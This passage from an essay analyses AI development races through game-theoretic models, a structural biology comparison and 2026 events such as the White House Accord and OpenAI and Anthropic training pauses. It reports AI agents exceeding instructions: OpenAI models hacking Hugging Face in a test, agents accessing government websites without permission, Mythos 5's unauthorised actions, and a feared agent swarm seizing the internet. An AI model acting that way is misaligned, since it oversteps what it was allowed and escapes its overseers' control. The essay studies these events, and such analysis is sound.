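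In an invented example, *V* is 100, *S* is 0.1, *I* is 10 and *D* is 500, and there is an 80 percent chance that the AI is safe. The leader's expected payoff is −38 and the follower's is −92. Both would get zero if neither deployed, but a player who thinks the other is about to deploy will prefer losing 38 to losing 92. If the disaster were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −138 and −192. The leader would still be 54 better off than the follower, so the temptation to deploy first would be exactly as strong.

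Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive if its enemy doesn't launch either, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant the country is to strike. In Tan's AI race, a player that waits doesn't have that safety.

The shortcut test gives the same result, though the share of the harm each player bears has little to do with it. Each player would suffer the disaster in full, but deploying does not raise the chance of harm because the other player was about to deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway.

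Ordinary lawsuits can't help if a disaster leaves nobody to bring them. Tan therefore suggests that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In a winner-take-all race between two players, the deposit would have to be 2*D* to make each player as cautious as the two would be if they decided together, because each loses *D* in a disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

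Sharing the prize would also work, though in the example the follower would have to receive about 48 percent of the benefit. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that these remedies need an authority with power over every player, and no world government exists. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary body that arranges cooperation between developers and spends its fees on safety research, but acknowledges that this would backfire if the research also made AI more capable.

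### If holding back lowers the risk

Tan's result depends on some strong assumptions. The rival must be ready to deploy an equally safe AI at once, both players must lose the same amount in a disaster, and the follower must get less than half of the prize. In the model, waiting makes AI safer because it allows more safety research, but a player who waits gets none of that benefit if the other deploys immediately. Tan acknowledges that real players may invest different amounts in safety and may not suffer equally.

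*D* matters again as soon as waiting makes a disaster less likely. Suppose the follower's restraint in the example gives the leader time to fix some problems. Waiting becomes the better choice if it raises the chance of a safe AI from 80 percent to about 91 percent. If the disaster is twice as bad, raising it to a little over 85 percent is enough. If *D* is 10,000, an improvement of about half a percentage point is enough. A worse disaster is then a stronger reason to wait, which is the ordinary intuition that Tan set out to overturn.

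The same change can also make the race worse if a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rivals', a belief that at most one player can be right about. If a player gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, the advantage of leading in the example rises from 54 to about 80, and it grows with *D*. Tan calls the extra amount the saviour premium, and thinks it helps explain why the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have said they need to be at the frontier.

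Some evidence suggests that it matters whose model comes first. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in the AI Security Institute's test, although that may partly reflect how often the institute ran each model. If models differ this much, Tan's assumption that both players' AIs are equally safe is a poor approximation.

Whether the rival really would go ahead matters even more. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. Both suffer a shared harm if either accelerates. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second 20, and a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates.

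- If the rival accelerates, a careful country can expect a prize of 36 and an accelerating one 60. The shared cost is the same either way, so it cancels out, as in Tan's model, and the country accelerates.
- If the rival is careful, accelerating raises the expected prize from 60 to 84 but brings on the shared cost. The country stays careful if that cost is more than 24.

When the cost is above 24, the two countries can settle into either both being careful or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, the rival will accelerate regardless. But competitors can also slow down during a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the leading firm pauses when the danger is great enough, because pausing lowers the risk.

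The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* estimates how likely a disaster has to be before mutual restraint can last. If neither side builds the AI, both get zero. A side that builds it alone wins *W* if the AI is safe and loses *D* if it isn't, so it will hold back when the chance of disaster is above *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. One commenter objected that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

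Tan's argument is therefore most convincing near the end of a race, when a company is confident that somebody else will deploy within weeks regardless of what it does. Earlier, a company can still influence how its rivals behave and how dangerous the first AGI will be. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that it may not do enough if it has many rivals.

Tan also applies the argument to gain-of-function research, where it seems weaker. If two laboratories keep the same dangerous virus, it can escape from either, so a laboratory that stops removes its own part of the danger whatever the other does. It also gives up less by letting the other go first, if credit is divided anything like citations in structural biology. If the split in the example were 56–44, *V* would have to be above 104 before either player wanted to lead, compared with 16 when the follower gets a tenth.

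## Combining the four differences in a worked calculation

The shortcut test can turn all four differences into a single number: the largest harm a racer would risk for a better chance of winning. Let the two finishers' rewards add up to 100, and measure harm in the same units. Suppose a shortcut adds 10 percentage points to the chance of finishing first and 1 point to the chance of harm. The racer gains by taking it as long as 0.10 × prize gap is greater than 0.01 × size of harm × borne share. Rearranging gives

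**largest tolerated harm = 10 × prize gap ÷ borne share**

The inputs are invented, except for two of the prize gaps. The gap of 12 is the actual gap between winning and losing papers in structural biology, and 42 is the gap biologists expect.

| Prize gap | Racer bears half the harm | Racer bears a tenth | Racer bears a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 240 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 42 | 840 | 4,200 | 42,000 |
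| 100 (winner-take-all) | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With a gap of 42, a racer who bears half the harm will risk causing harm of up to 840, and one who bears a hundredth will risk up to 42,000. At 42,000, the racer expects to gain 4.2 from the shortcut, while the expected harm to everyone is 420, more than four times what the two finishers together earn from the race.

Going from the real gap between winner and loser in structural biology to winner-take-all raises the tolerated harm only about eightfold. The winner then already gets everything, so the gap can grow much further only if the loser loses money, as a company with large debts might. If the winner made 130 and the loser lost 30, the gap would be 160.

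The share of the harm that a company bears can fall much further. If it falls from a half to a hundredth, the harm the company will tolerate rises fiftyfold. A company worth $1.5 billion that caused a $15 trillion disaster would bear at most one ten-thousandth of the harm.

Scientists don't always belong in the left-hand column, or AI developers in the right. A developer that bears nine-tenths of the harm from an embarrassing mistake on launch day will risk a harm of only about 467 at a gap of 42. In the same race, it could accept a harm 90 times as large if that harm fell mostly on strangers. A professor who never handles the virus may also bear very little of the harm from an outbreak.

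The 10 points that the shortcut adds to the chance of winning depend on the number of rivals and what they can see of each other. If the nearest rival is far behind, the same shortcut might add only 1 point, and the tolerated harm in the first example would fall from 840 to 84. That tenfold change is larger than the whole range of prize gaps in the table.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the share of the harm it bears shrinks as the harm grows. Suppose it can lose at most 400 in these units. A 1-point increase in the chance of disaster then raises its expected loss by at most 4. With a gap of 42, it gains 4.2 from the shortcut, so it goes ahead however bad the disaster would be. With a gap of 12, it gains 1.2, so it refuses the shortcut if it would lose more than 120 in a disaster.

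### What a larger prize does

The table measures harm relative to the rewards, so the tolerated harm in dollars grows in proportion to the prize. If the two finishers earn $1 billion between them, a harm of 840 in the table is $8.4 billion. If they earn $10 billion and split it the same way, it is $84 billion.

Suppose the credit for two rival papers were worth a total of $100,000 to the two teams. A harm of 840 would then be $840,000, one ten-thousandth of the harm in the $1 billion race. An ordinary paper therefore differs from a frontier model far more in the size of the prize than in the prize gap.

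A larger prize doesn't always make a company more reckless, because a company that earns more usually has more to lose. If the prize and the company's value both grow tenfold, the most it can lose is still 400 in these units, so it makes the same choices. This reasoning doesn't apply to harm to strangers, which costs the company no more when its market grows.

### A race among three developers

Gan's model seems to contradict the table. In its main case, competition for the prize speeds up development more than developers' disregard for harm does.

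Three equal developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A developer that spends 50 percent on capabilities reaches the goal in 18 months. Halving that share delays it by only about four months, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages.

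A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three developers' stakes. The danger rises with the models' capability and speed of improvement, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the usual level removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. In Gan's main case, the extra safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the total risk.

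Chance decides who wins the contest, but finishing earlier improves a developer's odds. A developer that finishes a year before two rivals who tie has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together. Finishing first is therefore much less of an advantage than in a race where the first to finish takes everything.

Gan then works out when a developer would accept one more month of delay. This depends on the value of a month, *V*, which is how much the cumulative hazard (the total danger over the whole journey) would fall if every developer took a month longer. Tan used the same letter for the benefit of safe AI. A *V* of 8.3 percent means the cumulative hazard falls by 0.083, which would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

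Racing developers keep speeding up until

***V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*p***

where

- *N* is the number of developers, which is 3.
- *r* is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. It measures how much less a reward is worth for each month it arrives later.
- κ (kappa) is the sensitivity of the contest to timing, 0.075. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08.
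- *p* is the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to receive, which is 0.5.

The right-hand side is the hurdle. A developer will slow down only if a month of delay removes at least that much danger.

### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

Suppose each developer will have a business worth 100 if it gets through the race safely, and the winner will also get a prize of 300. If each developer has a one-in-three chance of winning, its expected stake is 100 + 300/3 = 200.

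If one developer takes a month longer than its rivals, it loses 0.5, or 0.25 percent of its stake, by waiting. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, a further loss of 5, or 2.5 percent of the stake. The total loss is 5.5, or 2.75 percent of the stake.

But a single developer creates only a third of the danger, so its delay removes only a third as much as a delay by all three would. The delay is worthwhile only if *V* is at least 8.25 percent, three times 2.75 percent. In Gan's breakdown, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5, and the total rounds to 8.3 percent.

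If a common rule made all three developers wait, none would fall behind the others. They would lose only the 0.25 percent from discounting over the month, so the hurdle would be 33 times lower. Gan's common rule sets the research share that is best for the three developers together, not for the public.

| | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Length of journey | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
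| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research at first, so it would be very hard to get anyone to accept it. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the developers would do best with a research share of 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

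### More developers, more risk

Gan repeats the calculation with different numbers of developers.

| Developers | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Length of journey | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A new rival gives each developer one more competitor to take the prize from and a smaller share of the total danger to worry about. With four developers, each already puts everything into research except the 5 percent for safety. Adding a fifth changes nothing, because the other four can't go any faster.

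These results assume that adding a developer doesn't raise the total danger if everyone's research share stays the same. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each new developer adds danger of its own. Developers may then slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises with each addition, from one developer up to five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more rivals meant more haste. However, they divided fixed resources among more firms, while each newcomer in Gan's model brings its own computing power.

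### How much of the risk comes from the contest?

Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 12 percent. A common rule lowers it to 6 percent. The contest therefore seems to account for 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91 percent.

But if developers first start counting all the harm they do to one another, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it to 6 percent. The contest then accounts for 27 of the 69 percentage points, or 39 percent of the reduction. Gan reports both figures and their average, 65 percent.

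The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A cautious developer loses 2.5 percent of its stake per month to the contest. The contest adds 7.5 percent to the hurdle only because each developer counts just a third of the harm. If developers counted all of it, the contest would add 2.5 percent, so the other 5 percent comes from the two forces combined. Attributing the full 7.5 percent to the contest overstates the importance of competition and understates that of shared danger.

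The figures also depend on how Gan chose the inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then solved for the value of κ that produces this split. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent, so the contest had to account for the rest, or 91 percent of the total. That share therefore largely follows from the starting assumptions and doesn't measure what drives AI companies.

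Gan tests what happens if full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the extra risk from racing if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the extra risk than the contest does.

If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits. At 10 percent, a month of delay removes only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that remains without any contest, so developers would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed had no effect on who won.

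That case matters because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher's estimate of catastrophe was 5 to 10 percent. Gan seems right that the model needs a higher number than these general estimates, because it assumes a full-speed race. But anyone who puts the risk from a full-speed race at about 10 percent can't use the 91 percent figure.

### Harm to everyone else

Gan's model and the table disagree mostly because they count harm to different people. Gan counts only the developers' own stakes, and each developer bears a third of that harm, so ignoring the other two can only triple its hurdle. The table includes harm to the public, so the share a developer bears can be a hundredth or much less. Gan acknowledges leaving out losses beyond the developers' stakes and says that including them would change the standard for judging the race.

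Suppose a catastrophe also harmed the public 99 times as much as it harmed the three developers together. Each developer would then bear one three-hundredth of the total harm. They would race as before, because they were already ignoring harm to others. Ending the contest would still lower the risk from 75 percent to 12 percent.

But making each developer bear all the harm it causes would now lower its hurdle from 8.25 percent to about 0.03 percent, a hundredth of 2.75. This is well below the 0.25 percent under the common rule, so the chance of catastrophe should end up below 6 percent even if the contest continues. In Gan's version, which counts only the developers' stakes, the same remedy leaves the chance at 33 percent.

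So the contest can explain most of the speed, while the share of the harm that the developer bears explains why that speed is so bad for the public. A policymaker also has to consider which of the two is easier to change. Since a developer couldn't pay for such a catastrophe afterwards, the policymaker would have to limit speed or require a payment before deployment.

The prize gap also matters in Gan's model. In the example, the winner ends up with 400 and each loser with 100, a gap of 60 when any two developers' rewards are scaled to total 100. If the gap were 42 and κ stayed the same, the hurdle would be about 5.6 percent and the chance of catastrophe between 53 and 75 percent. With a gap of 12, the hurdle would be 2 percent and the chance between 12 and 33 percent. A developer that overestimated the gap as badly as biologists do would create a lot of unnecessary danger.

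A head start might matter less if customers found it easier to switch to a later model. If it had half as much effect on who wins, the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

### If everyone published at once

Gan also considers developers that immediately publish every discovery about making AI more capable. Rivals then learn everything a developer learns, so no developer can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each developer's research also speeds up all the others, so it changes the danger and timing for the whole industry together. The developer therefore weighs them as someone setting a common rule would. The hurdle falls from 8.3 percent to 0.25 percent, and developers voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule.

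Structural biologists keep their structures secret until they are ready to publish, which lets one team get ahead of another. AI developers that copied this practice would therefore still be racing.

Real companies would also have trouble getting close to Gan's ideal. If they published after a delay, each discovery would give its owner a head start as long as the delay, and research they never published would bring back much of the race. Foreign competitors could also read everything, and Gan doesn't model what they would do with it. The model covers only catastrophes in which AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend or escapes their control, not those in which criminals use published methods to build dangerous AI. That last omission seems serious enough that nobody should treat the result as a recommendation to publish everything.

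### The White House Accord

President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "morally binding" when six companies signed it on September 29, 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page accord calls for each company to have controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. It mentions possible future laws but sets no penalties. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

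The accord had no deadlines until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could apparently meet every deadline without delaying a model.

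In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can decide how much oversight they get. Gan's objection would apply even to strict audits. The accord doesn't change the number of developers, the prize or the advantage of finishing early, so the hurdle for slowing down is still 8.3 percent.

Audits could still make AI safer by getting companies to do more safety research. Gan tests this by raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5 percent to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 54 percent, but the developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into research, leaving none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

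When safety research becomes more productive, developers also undo part of the benefit. With a quarter more knowledge from each month of safety research, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent if no developer changed speed. But developers increase their research share from 50 percent to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold in Gan's model, because each company would gain by breaking it. If one of the three kept it anyway and cut its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals would cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three companies.

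Gan may be too pessimistic about promises, because developers in Gan's model choose their speed once and can't react if a rival cheats, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. But the accord would do little to help companies monitor each other, because it doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results and doesn't include an agreed pace to check them against.

The December deadline is therefore a fairly easy test of voluntary rules, since hiring an auditor barely slows a company down in the race. Missing it would be strong evidence against relying on companies' promises, but meeting it wouldn't show whether they would keep a promise that let a rival get ahead.

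## Whether scientists and AI companies behave as the comparison predicts

The shortcut test predicts that scientists will do their hastiest work on the projects with the most rivals. It also predicts that AI developers will test carefully for failures that would embarrass them, test less carefully for dangers to strangers, and avoid slowing down alone. Structural biologists behave much as predicted. AI developers have loosened some of their safety rules under competition, but in the second half of 2026 two of them also slowed down without waiting for others to do the same.

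### Rushed proteins

Charles Darwin complained that naming species after their discoverers put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein cite the complaint in *Race to the Bottom*, which tests whether competition also leads structural biologists to do hasty, careless work.

Scientists in their model weigh the benefit of improving a paper against the risk that a rival will publish first. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival will publish within the next month. Coming second reduces a paper's citations by 21 percent on average, so waiting a month would reduce the scientist's expected citations by about 1 percent. The scientist should wait if the extra work would increase them by more than that. A scientist who believes the loss is 59 percent, as biologists on average do, will expect waiting to reduce citations by about 3 percent and will publish sooner.

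Because important projects attract more competitors, the model predicts that scientists will do their poorest work on the most important problems.

To test this, Hill and Stein needed to know how important a protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They estimated this by predicting each structure's citations from facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it.

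They also needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the Protein Data Bank has several. One is refinement resolution, the smallest distance between layers of the crystal that the X-ray data can distinguish. A smaller distance means a sharper picture.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a structure that far below average is worse than about three-quarters of all structures.

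### Scientists with less reason to race

Promising proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for complexity barely changed the results. As a better check, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which are government-funded teams that solve a wide variety of structures to make later ones easier. These groups seem to care less about priority, since only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's.

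Quality fell more steeply with importance in ordinary laboratories, which race, than in these groups. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it should have fallen equally steeply in both. The two kinds of team may differ in other ways, such as equipment, but this is still good evidence that competition causes some of the haste.

A survey experiment by Hill and Stein supports this pattern. They described projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how promising or competitive each one sounded. The researchers expected promising projects to attract more competition, and said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive. People don't always do what they say in surveys. But the experiment avoids the problem of hard proteins, and it suggests that the pattern extends beyond structural biology.

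Other teams later make up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This is wasteful because improving a structure nearly always takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving rushed structures, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if they assume a wider range of costs per structure.

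These figures measure only the quality of the work. A blurry structure can't infect anyone, and other scientists can look up its resolution before relying on it. A biologist who settles for a blurry structure may still be careful to contain a virus, especially one that could kill the people working with it. So there is strong evidence that competition makes scientists hurry, but these figures don't show how often hurried scientists put people at risk.

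### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had six months with that model and found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

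OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Both accounts could be true. A company can automate much of its testing and still drop the slow, open-ended testing that revealed problems with GPT-4 after two months. But the report fits the prediction that developers will spend less time on tests that customers can't see.

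The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out what it must do before releasing a potentially dangerous model. Under the new version, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change and conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

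Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its promise to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities got ahead of its ability to control them. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic now promises to delay a potentially catastrophic model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

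That is a reasonable argument for a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals. A company would also be expected to say this if competition had made its old promise too damaging to its business. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case only because it had talked so much about safety.

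Around the same time, Anthropic saw how quickly a rival can step in. Hours after the Defense Department cut its use of Claude in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

Mills reported for Axios in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These concerns are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the companies had built the models too fast or that employees were doing their job by objecting before a release. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold models back.

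### Models the companies held back

AI developers have delayed models for safety since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

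The delays became more frequent in 2026.

| Announced | Developer | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI | Some work on its upcoming model Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, with no end date |
| Week of September 21 | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, until it had more safeguards |
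| September 28 | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Training of its next model, by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the August pause. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face during a test in July, and there were early signs that Astra would reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. The pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quoted OpenAI as saying it would try smaller training runs and look for more evidence of alignment before starting the largest one.

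OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development if a model became that dangerous. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons. The pause is probably the best evidence against the view that companies always drop their promises under competition. Days earlier, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

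OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hurry. Liu (2026) noted in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had grown 18 percent to $6.7 billion, which disappointed some investors because Anthropic had made more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI also estimated that the new monitoring needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

But Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra came out in September. OpenAI had never given a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much the pause delayed it, if at all. The pause may have set OpenAI back very little in the current round of the release race.

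In late September OpenAI paused training again after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

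### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, harder to steal. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

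*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic's February policy allowed it to refuse to delay unless it had a significant lead. Its six-week delay was therefore more than it had promised if it thought its lead was small, but less of a sacrifice than Amodei suggested if it thought its lead was large.

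The shortcut test can explain part of the decision. Anthropic would bear much of the loss if someone stole the weights and used or sold the model, so it has reason to spend time preventing theft. Better alignment also makes a model more useful to customers. A delay to test whether the model would help people harm third parties would be stronger evidence of unselfish caution.

In Gan's main case, a developer that fell six weeks behind two equal rivals would lose about 4 percent of its expected stake and lower the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. A selfish developer wouldn't accept that trade. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

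Investors may have thought that a safer company was worth more, or that a model guarded so carefully must be very good. Rumours also circulated that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay alone. Still, it suggests that investors didn't expect a six-week delay to lose Anthropic the race.

Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and a few days later, on the day the company's shares started trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Pressure like this gives the company more to lose by rushing, so it raises the borne share even when nobody has been hurt.

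### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei had called for pacing in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about the speed of development. AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of AI agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

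He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. Researchers can learn something from current models, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic promised to carry out one part of Amodei's plan regardless of what its rivals did. It would let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It had started doing so by the time of his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The rest of the plan needs cooperation between companies and between governments.

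The second essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal to block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

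To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. If it trained four such models a year, it would wait 56 days a year under its own rule and 240 to 360 under the proposed one. The difference gives some idea of how much less a company will do alone than it says all companies should do.

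Amodei also thinks that competition can make companies more careful. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Since AI developers compete hard for researchers, this could counter the pressure to cut corners, though he offers only his own account as evidence.

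In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention safety mainly to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that the company encourages others both to race toward superintelligence and to be careful, which does more harm than good if its own standards are too low.

Calling for a slowdown can also serve the leading company's interests. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first essay. A rule that slowed everyone equally would have helped Anthropic keep its lead. But OpenAI, which was behind in revenue, has also proposed limits.

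On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and would need adequate safeguards before each step up.

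OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring such a limit by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. This was a quick and fairly constructive response from a rival, but neither company has agreed to a limit that would stop it from training anything.

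### When flu researchers stopped

Scientists have paused dangerous work too. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details, and many scientists and journalists asked why anyone had made such a virus.

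On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. Researchers didn't declare the pause over until January 2013, and those who worked in the United States or with American funding still had to wait for new government rules.

This was much longer than the pauses that OpenAI (two weeks) and Anthropic (six weeks) announced, but the flu researchers had less to lose. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments and submitted their papers before they stopped. The advisory board withdrew its objection in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full later that year, so neither laboratory lost the credit it had raced for. The pause delayed their next experiments, but it also delayed those of their main competitors, who had signed the same letter.

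The researchers could also see who had signed, and they kept their salaries during their pause. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without any rival agreeing to do the same, and they still had computing bills to pay. Given what each group risked in the race, the companies' short pauses may have taken more restraint than the scientists' long one.

Both pauses came after something had alarmed the public. The flu researchers stopped after making the virus, and OpenAI paused training after its models had attacked Hugging Face. Neither case is evidence that people under competitive pressure will stop before a dangerous result, when stopping would do the most good.

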